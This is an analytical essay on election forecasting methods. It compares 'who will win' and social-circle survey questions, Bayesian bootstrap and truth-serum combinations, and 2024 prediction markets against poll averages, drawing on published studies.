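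Poststratification corrects for having the wrong mix of respondents, but most of the 2024 error seems to have come from what respondents believed about their neighbours. YouGov had already weighted its samples to represent each state's registered voters, and the neighbour answers were still far off. Even with the right number of Trump supporters in the sample, each of them would exaggerate Trump's support in their area.

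A pollster could instead measure the exaggeration and subtract it, as Rothschild and Wolfers did when they forecast elections from one party's voters. Using the precinct comparison, the pollster could calculate how far Trump and Harris supporters in different kinds of areas had misjudged the last election, then correct their answers about the next one by the same amounts. This requires the exaggeration to stay about the same from one election to the next. The Fox News polls give reason to doubt that it does, since the neighbour answers in 2020 were about 9 points too favourable to Trump in August and 15 in October, measured against the final result. Subtracting the August error from the October answers would have left Trump narrowly ahead in a national vote that he lost by 4.5 points.

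A pollster might not learn much from even accurate neighbour answers. Respondents can tell Democratic areas from Republican ones, but precinct returns from the last election already show this. A forecaster needs to know how an area has changed since then, and people who go by yard signs and long-standing impressions may be slow to notice. Essa and Jones suggest using local knowledge to adjust surveys on subjects other than elections for the people who don't respond. That may be more promising, because most subjects have no official count for every neighbourhood.

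## What prediction questions add to other forecasts

Anyone following an election can already look up a polling average, so the practical value of a prediction question depends on what it adds. A forecast adds information if combining it with the others improves accuracy, which even a less accurate forecast can do. Suppose one forecast typically misses by 2 points and another by 3. If their errors are unrelated, the best mix puts 31 percent of the weight on the worse forecast and typically misses by 1.7 points. If their errors have a correlation of two-thirds, the best mix puts no weight on the worse forecast.

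### The regression test

Rothschild and Wolfers used a test that the economists Ray Fair and Robert Shiller had developed for comparing forecasts. For the 311 ANES state races before 2008, they estimated

vote share = *a* + *b* × (forecast from intentions) + *c* × (forecast from winner answers)

If the intention forecast adds nothing, *b* should be near zero. After shrinkage, *b* was 0.18 with a standard error of 0.13, so it wasn't significantly different from zero, while *c* was 0.91 with a standard error of 0.04. When Rothschild and Wolfers averaged the two forecasts using the weights that best fitted the results, the winner answers got 90.4 percent of the weight.

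With a standard error of 0.13, *b* could be as high as about 0.4, so the test doesn't prove that the intention answers were worthless. But given the weights and the size of each forecast's error, combining them with the winner forecasts in the best mix would have reduced the error only from 6.0 points to 5.98.

Voting intentions got more weight when the answers about who would win were weaker. When Rothschild and Wolfers took those answers only from people voting Democratic, the whole sample's intentions got 38 percent of the weight. When they used only Republican voters' answers, intentions got 30 percent. The coefficient on intentions was clearly significant in both cases.

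Large samples should also shift weight toward the intention question, because they remove most of the sampling error that made the ANES intention figures so poor. Suppose one winner answer is worth seven intention answers, as in the informal-poll model, but each question also has an error that more interviews can't remove. Suppose that error is 2 points for intentions and 4 for winner answers, which is roughly what the ANES correlations imply for the latter. If the two questions' errors are unrelated, the winner answers should get 73 percent of the weight with 38 respondents, 28 percent with 1,000 and 20 percent with an unlimited sample. The 2 points is only a guess, but any similar figure also gives winner answers most of the weight in small samples and less than half in large ones.

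For their archive of larger polls, Rothschild and Wolfers only counted how often each question picked the winner and didn't run the regression. The 90 percent figure therefore comes from very small state samples, and a forecaster shouldn't use it to weight answers about who will win against a modern poll average.

### Adding winner surveys to the PollyVote

Graefe ran a more relevant test in 2015, using the PollyVote's combined forecast, which at the time was an equally weighted average of polls, prediction markets, expert judgments and statistical models. Graefe recalculated the forecast with winner surveys as a fifth component for the last 90 days of the six presidential campaigns from 1992 to 2012.

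| Forecast | Average error in points of the two-party vote |
|---|---|
| Winner surveys alone | 1.32 |
| Original PollyVote | 1.16 |
| PollyVote with winner surveys | 1.08 |

Adding the winner surveys improved the average even though they were less accurate than it was, so they must have contained information the other four components lacked. The gain was 7 percent, or less than a tenth of a point, and there was none in the earliest weeks of the 90 days. With only six elections, some or all of the gain may be luck. But the original average already included polls and markets, so improving it is a harder test of the winner question than beating a single poll.

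Graefe deliberately kept the weights equal because, with so few elections, weights estimated from past accuracy tend to fit chance patterns, and a simple average is hard to beat in practice. Equal weights are a disadvantage, however, when one component is much better than the rest. In October 2024 the PollyVote gave Harris 50.8 percent of the two-party vote and 276 electoral votes, according to Graefe. Her vote share was 1.6 points lower, so the PollyVote's error was smaller than the poll average's but much larger than that of the winner surveys alone. By then the PollyVote counted winner surveys among its "expectations" forecasts, one of four components, so they had at most a quarter of the weight.

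### The Bayesian bootstrap

A pollster who asks the same people several questions can combine each person's answers. Olsson, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues do this with three questions in *Combining survey questions with a Bayesian bootstrap method yields accurate election forecasts*. Respondents give the percent chance that they will vote for each candidate, and they estimate how the vote will split among their social contacts and among all voters in their state. The researchers call the last of these the "state-winner" question, although it asks for percentages instead of a name.

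They assume that the third answer is already a good forecast, based on everything the respondent knows. They then work out what evidence she must have had, measured in votes. If she expects 40 percent of her state to vote for Trump, 50 for Biden and 10 for others, she might be drawing on the equivalent of 20 votes, 8 of them for Trump. Those 8 could be her own vote, three friends' votes and four votes' worth of background evidence, such as news, polls and local gossip. The method has four steps.

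1. A regression estimates how strongly people's state forecasts depend on their own intentions and on their circles. Suppose the coefficients are 0.05 and 0.25. A circle then counts five times as much as the respondent's own vote, so it is worth five votes.
2. The respondent's own vote counts as one and has a coefficient of 0.05, so the total evidence is 1/0.05, or 20 votes. Subtracting one for her own vote and five for her circle leaves 14 votes of background evidence.
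3. The regression's errors show how much of the background evidence people share. If respondents with the same intentions and similar circles all give the same state forecast, they must have the same background evidence. The more they differ, the more of it is private. Suppose a tenth is private, or 1.4 votes per person, which leaves 12.6 shared votes.
4. The forecast adds up the evidence but counts the shared part only once. A hundred respondents contribute 100 votes of their own, 500 from their circles, 140 of private background evidence and 12.6 of shared evidence.

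Background evidence then makes up about 20 percent of the total. If the forecaster had counted the shared part once for every respondent, background evidence would have made up 70 percent, and the forecast would mostly have reflected the news.

The state forecasts already reflect people's own votes and circles. In the example, the weights on the three answers are 12 percent for intentions, 59 percent for circles and 29 percent for state forecasts. The real weights were similar, at 11, 65 and 24 percent in the 2018 House election and 13, 59 and 27 percent in the 2020 presidential election. They imply that respondents treated their circles as worth about five or six votes, about half of Rothschild and Wolfers's figure of eleven.

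The calculation uses no election results. This avoids fitting the weights to a handful of past elections, but it also means the weights reflect how respondents reason, whether or not they reason well. If people rely too much on their friends when they picture their state, the bootstrap will give those friends too much weight. Step 3 also treats a careless respondent who types a random number like someone with private information. Finally, the method assumes that people describe their circles accurately and that different respondents' circles are independent, and the 2016 polls gave reason to doubt both.

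### The 2018 and 2020 elections

Olsson and colleagues tested the method on the USC panel, with three waves of interviews before the 2018 election and six before the 2020 one. Each wave had 4,200 to 5,100 respondents. Olsson and colleagues registered their 2020 forecasts in advance. The table gives the average error in the Democrats' national lead, calculated from their wave-by-wave figures.

| Forecast | 2018 House | 2020 president |
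|---|---|---|
| Own intentions | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Social circles | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| State forecasts | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| Bootstrap | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Bootstrap with the 2018 estimates | | 0.7 |
| FiveThirtyEight's national figure | 1.1 | 2.6 |

In Olsson and colleagues' figures, the circle answers alone were closer on the lead than the bootstrap in seven of the nine waves, which contradicts their conclusion that the bootstrap typically beat every other method on this measure. The bootstrap did better when they scored the vote shares of all the parties, mostly because it gave minor candidates a smaller, though still too large, share. The version that reused the 2018 estimates is more impressive, since its only 2020 input was the answers themselves.

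In 2018 the bootstrap did about as well as FiveThirtyEight, which averaged many polls, and in 2020 it did much better. We would expect this if the circle question helps most when polls share an error, but the nine waves cover only two elections.

The researchers also examined why the circle answers helped. They asked more than 5,000 of the 2020 respondents about the age and education of their contacts, and the contacts they described matched the census better than the respondents did, even after weighting. Respondents also estimated how many of their contacts would hide their choice from a pollster out of embarrassment, fear or mischief. States with more hidden Trump voters by this measure had larger polling errors in Biden's favour, with a correlation of 0.47. This is weak evidence for hidden voters, because the measure multiplies the share who would hide their choice by Trump's share of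 the circle and is therefore automatically higher where Trump is popular. The correlation may only mean that polls did worst in Republican states.

The same questions pointed to the wrong winner in the 2020 presidential election. In Nieman Lab's *Election polls are more accurate if they ask participants how others will vote* (2020), Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report that both the circle answers and the state forecasts pointed to a narrow Trump victory in the Electoral College. They blame the small number of respondents in each state. Small samples surely contributed, but even a slight national error in Trump's favor would have been enough to change the predicted winner. Biden won Pennsylvania by 1.2 points, and he would have lost the election without it and the three states he won more narrowly. In the last wave, the circle answers understated his national lead by 1.1 points and the state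 forecasts understated it by 3.0. The intention question overstated it by 4.8, which made it a much worse forecast of the vote, but its error favored the candidate who won.

### The truth serum

Galesic and Bruine de Bruin mention a second way of combining answers, Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum. In *“Truth serum” mechanisms for survey research* (2019), Prelec explains that each respondent answers a question and then predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning that more people give it than respondents predicted. The score also rewards accurate predictions.

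Prelec's example is a survey asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It isn't, but 67 percent said yes. Respondents had predicted that 77 percent would, so the method selects "no", which was more common than predicted. People who know the right answer also know that many others won't, while those who get it wrong rarely suspect that they have.

In an election survey, Prelec gives extra weight to respondents with high scores. The weights are meant to correct for careless answers, which pull the result towards what everyone expected, but too much weight overcorrects. In the 2018 survey, the fifth of respondents with the lowest scores also predicted their own votes poorly, so the scores do seem to identify unreliable answers.

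The bootstrap uses people's predictions as evidence of how the state will vote, whereas the truth serum uses them as a benchmark for the other answers. That benchmark can mislead when a sample contains too many of one side's supporters. In the last 2020 wave, 52.4 percent of intentions were for Biden, but respondents on average predicted 47.9 percent. Because Biden voters were more common than predicted, the first part of the score would have given them more weight, even though the sample already overstated his lead. Galesic and Bruine de Bruin still report that the truth serum largely beat both the intention question and the poll average. They also applied it to the social-circle answers, which were already much closer to the result, and this may explain its accuracy.

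### Predictions with money at stake

Traders in a betting market buy contracts that pay a dollar if a candidate wins, so a price of 60 cents roughly means a 60 percent chance of winning. Rothschild and Wolfers suggest that markets have beaten polls because a bet, like an answer to a winner question, depends on what a person expects. If so, pollsters could get much of the same benefit by asking people who they expect to win.

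In the last month of the 2024 presidential race, the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi forecast the result more accurately than three poll-based models. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared them using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Polymarket scored 0.166 and Kalshi 0.185, while the poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

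That gap is limited evidence that markets forecast better than models, because it arose from the markets putting Trump slightly ahead while the models had the race tied. Someone who gave Trump a 57 percent chance every day would have scored 0.185, and someone who said 50 percent would have scored 0.25. If Harris had won, the same forecasts would have scored 0.32 and 0.25, and the models would have done better. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so those results add little independent evidence.

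Crane and Strumpf's other test is closer to a test of added information. They imagine a trader who believes a model and bets against Kalshi whenever the two disagree. A profit would mean that the model contained information the price didn't reflect. On the national race, the trader lost between 92 cents and the whole dollar for each dollar staked. In 24 House districts, where trading totaled only $236,000, a trader who believed FiveThirtyEight made 58 cents per dollar. Other forecasts seem to add the most to market prices in races where few people bet, and pollsters could cheaply ask a winner question in those races.

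Kalshi's traders were 86 percent male, and half were under 30. Most of the money came from heavily Democratic areas, but 60 percent of it backed Republicans. As with the one-party samples from the ANES, people who don't resemble the electorate can still forecast it, though the reasons differ. A survey counts everyone's answer once, and the forecaster has to correct for partisan optimism. In a market, frequent traders with a lot of money set the price, and Crane and Strumpf found no link between those traders' positions and the politics of their home areas.

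Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, are much less impressed by the markets. They studied more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and found that 93 percent of those on PredictIt did better than chance, compared with 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket. Prices for identical contracts differed between exchanges, which shouldn't happen if traders use all the available information. By contrast, Crane and Strumpf rank Polymarket first and PredictIt last on the presidential race. The two studies probably disagree because Clinton and Huang count thousands of contracts, many presumably minor.

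Cutting, Hughes-Berheim and colleagues (2025), in *Are Betting Markets Better than Polling in Predicting Political Elections?*, also favour Polymarket over polls, but their comparison is flawed because they treat Trump's average poll share, about 45 percent, as a 45 percent chance of winning.

It is hard to tell whether winner questions added anything to the markets' forecasts in 2024. In *Citizen Forecasting of the 2024 Presidential Election*, published on 23 October, Leiter and Lewis-Beck reported four polls in which more Americans expected a Trump win than a Harris win. The markets also favored Trump, but respondents could read the odds in the news, and traders could read the polls or, like Théo, commission their own. Théo's bets may also have raised Trump's price on Polymarket, which averaged 2.4 points higher than on Kalshi, though Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that gap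 his bets explain.

A post on Gelman's blog, *Political Prediction and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025), proposes that forecasters start from the market odds, then use the change in a poll-based model to decide how far a new poll should move them. Models are better than people at weighing one surprising poll against many older ones.

### Why few pollsters use these questions

Pollsters ask who will win but rarely turn the answers into a forecast. YouGov and Pew asked this in 2026, and Cutting and colleagues note that Emerson College has started asking too. Rothschild and Wolfers put the weight that pollsters, campaigns and the press give these answers at "effectively 0%". They cite a Fox News poll from September 2008 in which John McCain led on voting intention while more people expected Obama to win. The headline was about McCain's lead, and Rothschild and Wolfers think almost any news organization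 would have made the same choice.

Some pollsters, including YouGov's researchers, don't see forecasting as their job. An intention question shows them which groups support a candidate, which a winner question can't do. Galesic told Complexity Science Hub that her team had presented its results at survey research conferences and found little interest. She finds this puzzling but grants that pollsters can have valid reasons for keeping their methods. By repeating the same question at every election, they can track their errors and adjust for them. That is a good reason to be slow to adopt the social-circle question, which Galesic's team has asked only since 2016, but a weaker reason to ignore the winner question, which has a record decades longer.
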